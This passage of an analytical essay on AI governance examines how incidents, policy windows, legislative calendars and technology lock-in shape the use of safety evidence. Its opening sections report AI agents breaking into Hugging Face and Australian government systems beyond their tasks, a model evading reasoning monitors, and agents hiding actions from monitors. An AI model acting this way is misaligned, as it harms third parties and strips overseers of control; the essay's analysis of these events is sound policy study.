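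The research that could reveal such mistakes may become harder too. One way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes down as it works. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring, according to OpenAI's report. Mowshowitz expects that the method will soon have little value where it matters most. If he is right, a company that waits for better evidence before limiting its use of AI researchers might end up with worse evidence.

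Companies can still change direction quickly when they want to. During its security drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training to safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. But this moved existing staff between jobs, and taking a job back from AI would be harder if the people who used to do it had left.

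### What the pauses could not undo

In the recall example, the laboratory still lost 12 on an unsafe model after recalling it. The 2026 incidents left similar losses, and organisations that had no say in the tests bore much of the burden. Hugging Face had to contain an attack and report it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

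Experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Fortune, 2026). This excludes what the victims spent. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). Some of that activity may have been trivial, but each organisation would have had to check for itself whether it was.

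Some victims did not learn for months that an AI agent had accessed their systems. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research Australian health spending got into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then into three more government systems. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* attributes this account to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government in September, almost three months after it happened.

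The Medicare website holds only totals and is separate from the systems that store individual claims, so the direct harm was probably small. The delay would have mattered far more if the agent had reached patients' records. Until September, the government had no reason to look for further damage or warn other agencies. OpenAI already knew for part of that time and could have shortened the delay just by sending a message.

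OpenAI also lost an opportunity, because the agent entered the website about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed at the time, it would have had another reason to tighten its security before July. By August, the same information could only add to what the company had already learned from a more serious incident.

### Whether a written promise keeps a decision open

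A company can promise in advance to stop if the evidence turns out badly. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, Anthropic said it would pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

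Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead. *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a post on the personal blog gu-log, notes that OpenAI and Google had published similar policies but had not promised to stop training, and that the US federal government had not passed a law requiring it. The post describes Anthropic's reasoning as pragmatic but "deeply unsettling". The new policy includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as commitments.

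Critics can fairly object that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company. If a company drops the promise because its rivals have not made one, the promise never protected anyone from competitive pressure. It can also be true that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the next powerful model may come from someone less careful. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which would address the concern about rivals but would need their agreement.

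The release example gives a rough estimate of a promise's value. The 90% test was worth 4.6 to a laboratory that holds every flagged model, so a promise that raises the chance of holding a flagged model from 50% to 80% adds about 1.4. If the laboratory has a 50% chance of dropping the promise before it matters, the promise adds only about 0.7.

The events of that summer suggest that a pledge is neither necessary for a pause nor enough to guarantee one. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's written rules seemed to affect its behaviour. When it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, and kept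 many research jobs on hold until they met its strictest security standard. But OpenAI writes those rules, judges whether a model has reached a risk threshold, and has said it will revise them.

### Whether pauses respond to evidence or publicity

The pauses in July and August followed serious, public incidents, so it is hard to tell whether the companies were responding to the danger or the publicity. Cases that outsiders did not yet know about are more informative. Anthropic went back three days in February and froze its training tasks in April, months before its incidents became public. OpenAI also paused its long-running model before telling the public about the problem, but it failed to act on private warning signs before the July attack. The companies also chose which private cases to disclose, and had little reason to publicise warnings they had ignored.

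A complete record would be much better evidence. Each company could list every internal warning above a severity it had set in advance, whether or not the warning became public, and state what it did in response. Suppose a company paused after 8 of 10 serious warnings that became public. If it also paused after 7 of 10 equally serious warnings that stayed private, it was probably responding mainly to evidence. If it paused after only 1 of the 10 private warnings, it was probably responding mainly to publicity.

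How a pause ends can also show whether a company is responding to evidence. A company that is should write down what it needs to fix and resume when it has fixed it, however long that takes. Someone outside the company should be able to check that it has. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, analysed the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May. In October, the two organisations reported that a separate review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

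The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best sign so far that evidence can stop a commercial launch, since OpenAI's own tests revealed the faults. But OpenAI cancelled it about a week after pausing training for the second time, when the company was already under heavy criticism, so the criticism may explain the decision instead. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to see the test results and know whether OpenAI had decided beforehand that results that bad would stop the release.

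## When laws are open to new evidence

A law could force AI companies to show outsiders their test results and decide in advance which results would stop a release. Legislators are unlikely to pass such a law just because a study shows it would help, since they have far more problems than they can deal with. Evidence is most useful to them in the short periods when they are ready to act, and the timing of those periods often has little to do with research.

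### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why the US government acts on some problems and ignores others for decades. He argued that major change needs a problem that policymakers recognise, a ready-to-use proposal, and the political will to adopt it, all at the same time. These usually develop separately. An accident can draw attention to a problem overnight, and an election can change what politicians are willing to do, but experts may have worked on a proposal for years before either happens. Kingdon called the brief period when all three come together a policy window. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) compares it to a space launch, which controllers call off unless every condition is right.

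The proposal usually takes the longest to develop, because many people have to criticise and revise it before enough of them accept it. Kingdon concluded that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

The US Congress had a window of this kind in late 2026, for limits on chip exports to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia and its chief executive that began with a newspaper report on 29 October. Within weeks, lawmakers were circulating revised language from four existing bills, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill. A researcher who started studying chip smuggling the day the story broke would have had about two months before the end of the year, while the people who had already drafted bills only had to revise them.

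Governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas, and Signé (2026) examines why in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. They may also adopt only a vague version of a policy. Cairney gives the example of British governments that enthusiastically supported "prevention", meaning public services that step in before people's problems become serious, but seldom discussed exactly what those services would do. Even if a study comparing two specific programmes arrived on time in a window like that, policymakers might not be choosing between them.

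Some windows are predictable. Cairney cites a study of Canadian politics that found elections opened windows more often than anything else, and a team can plan for an election years ahead. He also reports that one determined person can have more influence in a small government than in Washington, and that governments can save years by copying a policy another government has already worked out.

### Fixed calendars

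Even when politicians want to act, they can pass laws only when their legislature is sitting.

| Legislature | When it can pass laws | What happens to bills it has not passed |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Throughout a two-year term | They lapse, next on 3 January 2027 |
| California | Until mid-September in odd years and the end of August in even years | Many can carry over from the odd year to the even one, then they lapse |
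| Utah | About 45 days from January each year | They lapse |
| Texas | 140 days from January in odd years, unless the governor calls a special session | They lapse |

A short delay to a study can therefore delay its use for much longer. If a team plans to report to Utah's legislature in February but finishes in April, legislators cannot normally act on the result until the following January. In Texas, finishing two months late could delay action by almost two years. If a result is equally likely to be ready at any time, the average wait is about six months for a short annual session and about a year for a short session held every second year.

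A failed bill can be reintroduced. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was unfixable, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in that Senate, and Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he plans to bring the bill back in the next session. A study that was too late for the first bill could help him draft the second. But the White House opposed the first bill outright, so a better study might not have saved it.

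### California's second attempt

Evidence that arrives too late for one bill can still inform the next, as happened in California. In August 2024, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered the AI models that were most expensive to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have allowed the state to sue them over serious harm.

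Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it judged models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them, and he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". On the same day, he announced that leading AI experts would help the state develop better rules.

The experts published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and published the final version on 17 June, almost nine months after the veto and too late to affect the decision on SB 1047. But the legislature was sitting until mid-September, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, already had a narrower bill, SB 53, under way. It at first dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing service. About three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements for large developers to publish their safety plans and report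 serious incidents, which he said were based on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

If the experts had taken three months longer, they would have missed the 2025 session. Wiener could probably have carried his bill over to 2026, so the report would still have been useful, but a year later.

It is hard to tell how much the evidence changed Newsom's mind. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, without the shutdown requirement or the compulsory audits, and some companies that had disliked the earlier bill could accept it. Legislators also left out most of the outside checks on companies' claims that the experts had recommended. Newsom might have signed a bill this mild without any report, but the report gave him a public reason to sign, and it gave Wiener a list of measures that the governor's own advisers had endorsed.

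The experts finished in time because they mainly reviewed existing research and the history of other industries. They could not have run a two-year trial between the veto and the next bill.

Other legislators have used similar provisions. Like SB 53, Fiefia's bill applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, put the heaviest duties on developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year, and allowed 15 days to report an incident. A leading bill in Congress uses the same computing threshold. A finding that improves one law can therefore improve several others without anyone repeating the research, but a badly chosen threshold can spread just as easily.

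### What the EU can change without a new law

The European Union was slower than California, so its law stayed open to new evidence. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal based its rules on how an AI system would be used, for example to screen job applicants, and had almost nothing on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. In December 2023, they agreed on a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed the Act within a year, it would have needed a second law to cover them.

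The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act left most of the detail on how to do this to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published three drafts before the final version on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began. So researchers who had missed the main political negotiations had another 19 months to influence what companies would have to do.

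Parts of the Act can still change without a new law. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The next table lists the main ways to change the Act under the text that became law in 2024.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The computing threshold in Article 51 | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months |
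| The list of high-risk uses | The Commission, within limits that the Act sets |
| The code of practice | Its drafters, with the Commission's AI Office organising the revision |
| The list of banned practices | The Parliament and the member states, by a new law |
| The dates when duties begin | The Parliament and the member states, by a new law |

The Commission can lower the threshold or add an individual model that falls below it, so a finding that the threshold misses dangerous models could be useful even years after the vote. But the Commission cannot use these powers to ban a model or create a new duty, so only legislators can act on evidence that the duties themselves are inadequate. SB 53 delegates less than this. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make any changes.

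A new law can sometimes take effect within months. Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to take on new duties on 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards explaining how to comply were behind schedule. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the duties were due to begin. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the changes as the first formal amendments to the Act.

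The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved to August 2028. Suppose a team began a two-year study of hiring software in August 2025 to help regulators decide what to check first. Under the original date, its findings would have come a year after the duties began. They will now come four months before, which the team could not have known when it started.

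The postponement will also delay some of the evidence that researchers and regulators need to judge whether the rules work, because the high-risk duties include keeping records and reporting serious incidents. Job applicants will go without the Act's protection for 16 more months.

### Between signature and application

A legislature can pass a law long before it applies, and officials often settle the technical details in between. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its law on the most powerful AI models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The law, which applies from January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. That office still has to decide details such as what information it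 needs from companies. Illinois's SB 315 leaves a similar gap between when it is signed and when it applies.

These gaps suit researchers who can answer a narrow question quickly. For example, an official deciding what an incident report should contain could use a ten-week review of which facts investigators lacked after earlier incidents. A three-year study of whether incident reporting prevents accidents would arrive too late for that decision, though it could inform a later revision.

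Opponents of a law can also use the time between its passage and the date it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed it to the end of June 2026. About six weeks before that date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Anyone can try to influence a law while it can still be changed, and companies can usually afford to send more people to do so than researchers can.

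### Congress and the states

Congress could eliminate some state decisions by overriding state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. By 2 December 2026, it had neither done so nor passed a comprehensive AI law of its own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The executive branch has since acted without new legislation from Congress. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules would override conflicting state ones.

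In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House proposal, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements for risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties for developers in these areas.

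On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a different approach called floor pre-emption, in which Congress would set minimum rules and states could keep or pass stricter ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

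The form of pre-emption affects which research remains useful. Suppose ten states would each consider an AI safety bill in the next three years. If Congress froze state law for those three years, a study published after one year could not inform any of the ten bills, though it might still inform a single decision by Congress. If Congress instead set a floor, meaning minimum rules that states may exceed, a study showing that the federal rules are too weak could still lead states to pass stronger ones, but only Congress could act on a study showing that the rules are needlessly strict.

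Fiefia opposes a three-year freeze because states might need to respond to new risks before it ends. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel on 1 December, according to Keith. He also argued that states can try different approaches and show Congress what works. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that different rules in each state are expensive, especially for small companies, and can contradict each other. Both concerns are reasonable, but Congress will learn little from the states if most of them copy the same law. To compare approaches, researchers need states that differ in some important respect, such as whether they require independent audits.

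If Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act by 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. That would be a small setback, since Trahan is already rewriting it, and it would give researchers another chance to influence the text. Passing it will be harder. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Democrats will also be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, so the recognised problem and ready proposal that Kingdon describes both seem to exist, but there may not be enough political will among Republicans.

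### Whether to wait for evidence

When a legislature has a chance to pass a law, it may have to act before the evidence is good. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by 96 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma". If legislators act early, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, people may be harmed in the meantime.

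The dilemma is less severe when one of the two mistakes is easier to correct. Legislators cannot reverse an AI-assisted epidemic, but they can give a rule an expiry date or let an agency adjust its threshold, so that they can still use information that arrives later. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. However, a rule can also do lasting damage, for example by driving a small developer out of business, and expired rules are not always easy to replace once the opportunity to legislate has passed.

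*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that legislators can often avoid the dilemma. It distinguishes between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

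They list 15 such measures, including registering powerful models with the government, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None requires people to agree first on which risks are real. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted another five by February 2025. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

Casper and colleagues' main argument for these rules is that companies control much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the technical and management choices that led to it, so outside researchers could not learn from them. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later see. Legislators who wait for companies to volunteer proof of harm may wait a long time. Casper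 and colleagues show that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

The usual objection to reporting rules is that the paperwork is a burden and that the rules will later turn into bans. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that a democracy should be free to pass stricter rules if the evidence persuades it to. I find the second answer convincing but the first only partly so, because a rule that is easy for a company with thousands of staff to follow may be expensive for a smaller one.

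A more serious problem is that the information a process rule produces is useful only if it informs a later decision, which may come too late. Suppose a state passes a reporting law in 2027, receives its first full year of reports in 2028, and votes on stricter rules in 2029. If a dangerous model comes out in 2028, legislators will learn what happened from the reports, but too late to prevent it. They might also treat the reporting law as sufficient and miss the chance to pass stricter rules. People who expect superintelligence within a year or two therefore have a reason to ask for limits on development now, despite the weaker evidence.

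Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers were more cautious about such limits in 2024. Casper and colleagues quote them saying that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. A high standard protects the public from expensive rules against dangers that turn out to be imaginary. How high it should be depends on the losses from regulating an imaginary danger and from failing to regulate a real one, as the release example shows.

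In that example, a flag from the 90% test raises the chance that the model is unsafe to 69%, well above the 25% needed to justify holding it. But if the law lets the regulator act only when the chance is above 90%, the regulator has to ignore the flag, and the test loses its whole value of 4.6. A second flag from an independent, equally accurate test would raise the chance to 95%, but by then the company may have published the weights. A 90% standard would make sense only if wrongly holding a safe model did nine times as much harm as releasing an unsafe one.

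By July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group were arguing that policy should help produce evidence as well as respond to it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and give legal protection to independent researchers. These proposals have a lot in common with Casper's list. The group included Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who had led the work on California's report. The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules, and about whether a disaster might come before the evidence that would justify preventing it.

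They also recommended "if-then" rules, in which a government decides beforehand how it will respond to a particular research finding. For example, a law could say that if independent testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a virus, its developer must keep the weights private. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Such a rule would remove much of the adoption lag, because nobody would have to pass a new law after the finding. Getting the finding would still take time, though. The laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues took almost eight months to report.

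Events since 2024 have given each side some support. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That evidence is still missing. But OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and other organisations, so legislators who wanted proof that AI systems could carry out serious cyberattacks now have it. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law, so a lack of evidence was not the only obstacle.

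### Preparing before the window opens

If Kingdon is right, researchers should do most of their work before a window opens. Suppose that windows for a certain law last six months and open at random with a median wait of 4 years, and that the relevant study takes two years. A team that starts when a window opens will miss it, while a team that starts now can keep its finished result for the next window even if it misses one. If such results also go out of date at random, after a median of 4 years, there is a 50% chance that a window will open while the result is still valid. If the median is 12 years, the chance is 75%.

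This favours research that stays useful over time. A team that wants to measure the abilities of current models can still develop the test in advance and run it on the newest model when a law is open to new evidence.

Several case studies fit Kingdon's advice. *Uptake of evidence in policy development* examines Uganda's decision to stop charging patients in public clinics. By the time a presidential election came, researchers had already circulated surveys showing that people saw the fees as a problem, and both candidates in the study had put the issue in their manifestos. *Honest advocacy for nature* describes how a British review of wildlife protection benefited from a new government that had promised to be the greenest ever and was then embarrassed by a row over selling public forests. The window gave previously ignored knowledge a chance to have an effect.

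In *Research, evidence and policymaking*, Ugandan policy actors said that officials are more receptive to evidence when it is timely and when a political window is open. They also mentioned the quality of the research, whether it suited local conditions, and whether anyone in government had asked for it, so timing may explain only part of officials' receptiveness.

None of this shows that early research usually succeeds. Researchers tend to write case studies about evidence that governments used, and thousands of well-prepared proposals may never have had a window. One review found 311 applications of Kingdon's theory published between 2000 and 2014, but Cairney complains that most research on the theory applies it superficially, which makes the cases hard to compare. The California report is a partial exception, since Newsom's experts began after the veto and still finished in time by summarising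 existing research. That suggests a division of labour in which slow studies come first and a small team turns them into advice once legislators are paying attention.

An experiment could test this directly. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* describes a randomised trial in which researchers emailed summaries of research to US state legislators and measured how the legislators used research in public. A similar trial could send the same summary to some legislators three months before a session and to others after it had begun, then compare the bills the two groups wrote.

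## Whether AI design is becoming fixed

Lock-in is a state in which switching to another design or rule has become too difficult to be likely. Nearly all of the most capable language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and companies have since fitted their chips, software and staff to it. A legislature can amend a law in its next session, but nobody can change how a whole industry builds AI by holding a vote. If someone finds a safer design in 2032, developers may have too much invested in the old one to switch.

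### How an early lead picks the winner

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can lock a market into one technology. His model applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. Makers learn to improve a popular product, for example, and its users benefit from being compatible with each other.

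Puffert's *Path Dependence* reprints a numerical example from Arthur. Two designs, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers would get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half would get the reverse. Each sale of a design adds 0.1 to the payoff every later buyer gets from it. At first everyone buys their favourite. But if A gets more than 20 sales ahead, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and nobody buys B again. With these numbers, one design locks out the other after about 440 sales on average. A lead of 10 sales raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 74%.

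Neither design in that example is better for everyone, but in Arthur's second example the better design loses. All the buyers are alike. A gives each buyer a benefit of 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier sale of A, and B gives 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier sale of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. After 100 sales, the buyers have received a total of 1,495 from A, but B would have given them 1,885.

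Suppose a study shows that B improves faster. If the study comes out before the first sale, buyers as a group should choose B as long as more than about 60 of them will ever arrive. If it comes out after 100 people have bought A, the next buyer would get 20 from A and 4 from B, and switching is worthwhile only if more than about 160 further buyers are coming. A subsidy of 7 per buyer would have been enough to get B started at the beginning, but after 100 sales of A it would have to be more than 16. Arthur (1983) warns in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small subsidies do nothing for a technology that the market has excluded, while large ones can drive out the technology that won.

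He also describes how both technologies can survive if further sales stop improving either product, because the leader then no longer pulls away. In AI, a safer design would have a better chance if extra money, users and engineers stopped improving transformers.

### The argument over the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), its inventor arranged the letters to stop the metal bars of an early typewriter from jamming. The United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival typewriters soon avoided the jamming, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with one row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

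Then, in the late 1880s, people began learning to type without looking at the keys, using a method designed for QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists more reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too. David attributes the lock-in to three conditions: the parts of the system had to match, sharing one system made it cheaper for everyone, and the investment in skills was hard to reverse.

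David believed that settling on QWERTY was a serious mistake. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. Puffert explains that they showed the experiments were dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. He adds that they never answered David's point about how typing lessons helped QWERTY win. David may therefore be right about how the industry settled on QWERTY but have overstated the harm it did.

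*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a later paper by Liebowitz and Margolis, separates mistakes that nobody could have recognised at the time from those that people could have recognised and avoided. They think the avoidable kind is rare, because anyone who knows a product is better can profit from that knowledge. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and charge later ones more.

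Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is the video recorder. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, still lists VHS as an inferior technology that locked in. But Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Sony's rival format, Betamax, had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS went on sale there in 1977 with a recording time of four hours, twice that of Betamax, and was outselling it within months. Betamax lost its early lead to a product with a feature that buyers wanted.

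This is more encouraging for better AI than for safer AI. People who bought VHS recorders got the longer recordings themselves, but much of the benefit of a safer AI system would go to people who never buy it. The company that owns the design can't charge those people, so it has less money to win over early customers. A law that made developers pay for the harm their systems cause would help, because developers would save money by switching to the safer design.

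### Ideas that suit the chips

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, which include transformers, had to wait for suitable hardware. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only after people began running them on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games. Hooker warned that specialised chips were making it more and more expensive to pursue unusual ideas.

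The transformer suited GPUs very well because, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains, it relies mostly on large, regular matrix calculations, which GPUs can split into many parts and do at once. A design that trains efficiently attracts more tests, better software and more money, which improve it further. But the paper adds that this does not prove any alternative is better. The best design would attract money too, so the transformer's popularity alone is weak evidence of lock-in.

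Specialised chips can make it more expensive to switch to a new AI design. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes research that does not suit today's chips as "a high-risk long shot" at best. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists inflexibility and dependence on one company's products as drawbacks of chips built only for AI. However, it also describes GPUs, which are more flexible, as the usual choice for training the largest models, and specialised chips as the usual choice for running finished models in large volumes. If that is right, a developer could train a new kind of model on its existing equipment but would have trouble serving it cheaply to millions of customers.

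*Modernizing Amdahl's Law (2026)* gives a reason to expect that even specialised chips will stay fairly flexible. Google's AI chips speed up a broad class of calculations rather than one particular model. Building a chip around a narrower method is risky because better software may soon make that method unnecessary. Chips like Google's are a serious obstacle only to AI designs that need an entirely different kind of calculation.

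### What two safer designs would need

Research on a safer design is useful only if developers can still adopt the design when it is ready, and choose to. If *B* is the benefit of adopting it, *p* the chance that the research succeeds, and *s*(*t*) the chance that the choice is still open after *t* years and developers then switch, the research is worth

$$V(t) = B \times p \times s(t)$$

Suppose that the benefit is 100, the research has a 20% chance of success and takes six years, and the median time until the choice closes is four years. By the halving rule, there is a 35% chance that the choice will still be open when the research finishes. If developers would then switch 30% of the time, the research is worth about 2.1. Finishing four years sooner would double that value, and so would making the design easy enough to adopt that developers would switch 60% of the time, for example by letting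 it run on existing chips. A team may find the second improvement much easier.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is one such design. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop it with about $30 million in donations. Scientist AI would only explain and predict, whereas most AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts' outputs would include estimates of uncertainty. To compete with agents, Scientist AI would have to make good predictions at the scale of the best commercial models, and customers would have to accept a system that does not act for them.

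The system could also be used as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an ordinary agent's next action will do harm, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. A company could add this check to the agents it already sells. This would probably bring a smaller benefit than replacing agents entirely, but developers would be much more likely to adopt it, and they could still do so after the industry had settled on agents.

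The guaranteed-safe-AI agenda, which Bengio and other researchers set out in 2024, aims to prove that an AI system will be safe instead of predicting whether it will be. This requires a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that checks a proof that the system will have only acceptable effects. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme of this kind.

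The proof would only be as good as the model of the world behind it. An engineer can describe a power grid fairly completely, but nobody has an equally good description of how people will react to a persuasive chatbot. The method could therefore be ready for some industrial uses long before it is ready for a general-purpose assistant. The AI progress that threatens to fix the choice of design may also speed up this research, since long proofs take people a lot of work and AI systems are becoming good at writing them.

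### What has changed since 2017

AI has changed a great deal since 2017, but some parts of its design have changed much less than others.

| Part of the design | Usual choice in 2026 | Main changes since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for large matrix calculations | Much faster and more specialised |
| Network | Transformer | Hybrids that replace some of its layers |
| Training | Predicting text, then reinforcement learning | Learning from human feedback, then long written reasoning |
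| Use | Agents that carry out tasks | Began with systems that only produced text |

Reasoning models changed how developers train and use AI, but they did not need a new type of network or chip. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and other companies soon released similar models. Hybrid models changed part of the network itself. In a transformer, each new word draws on all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 released in March 2024, uses this mechanism in only one of every eight layers and a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest. It still runs on the same chips as standard transformers.

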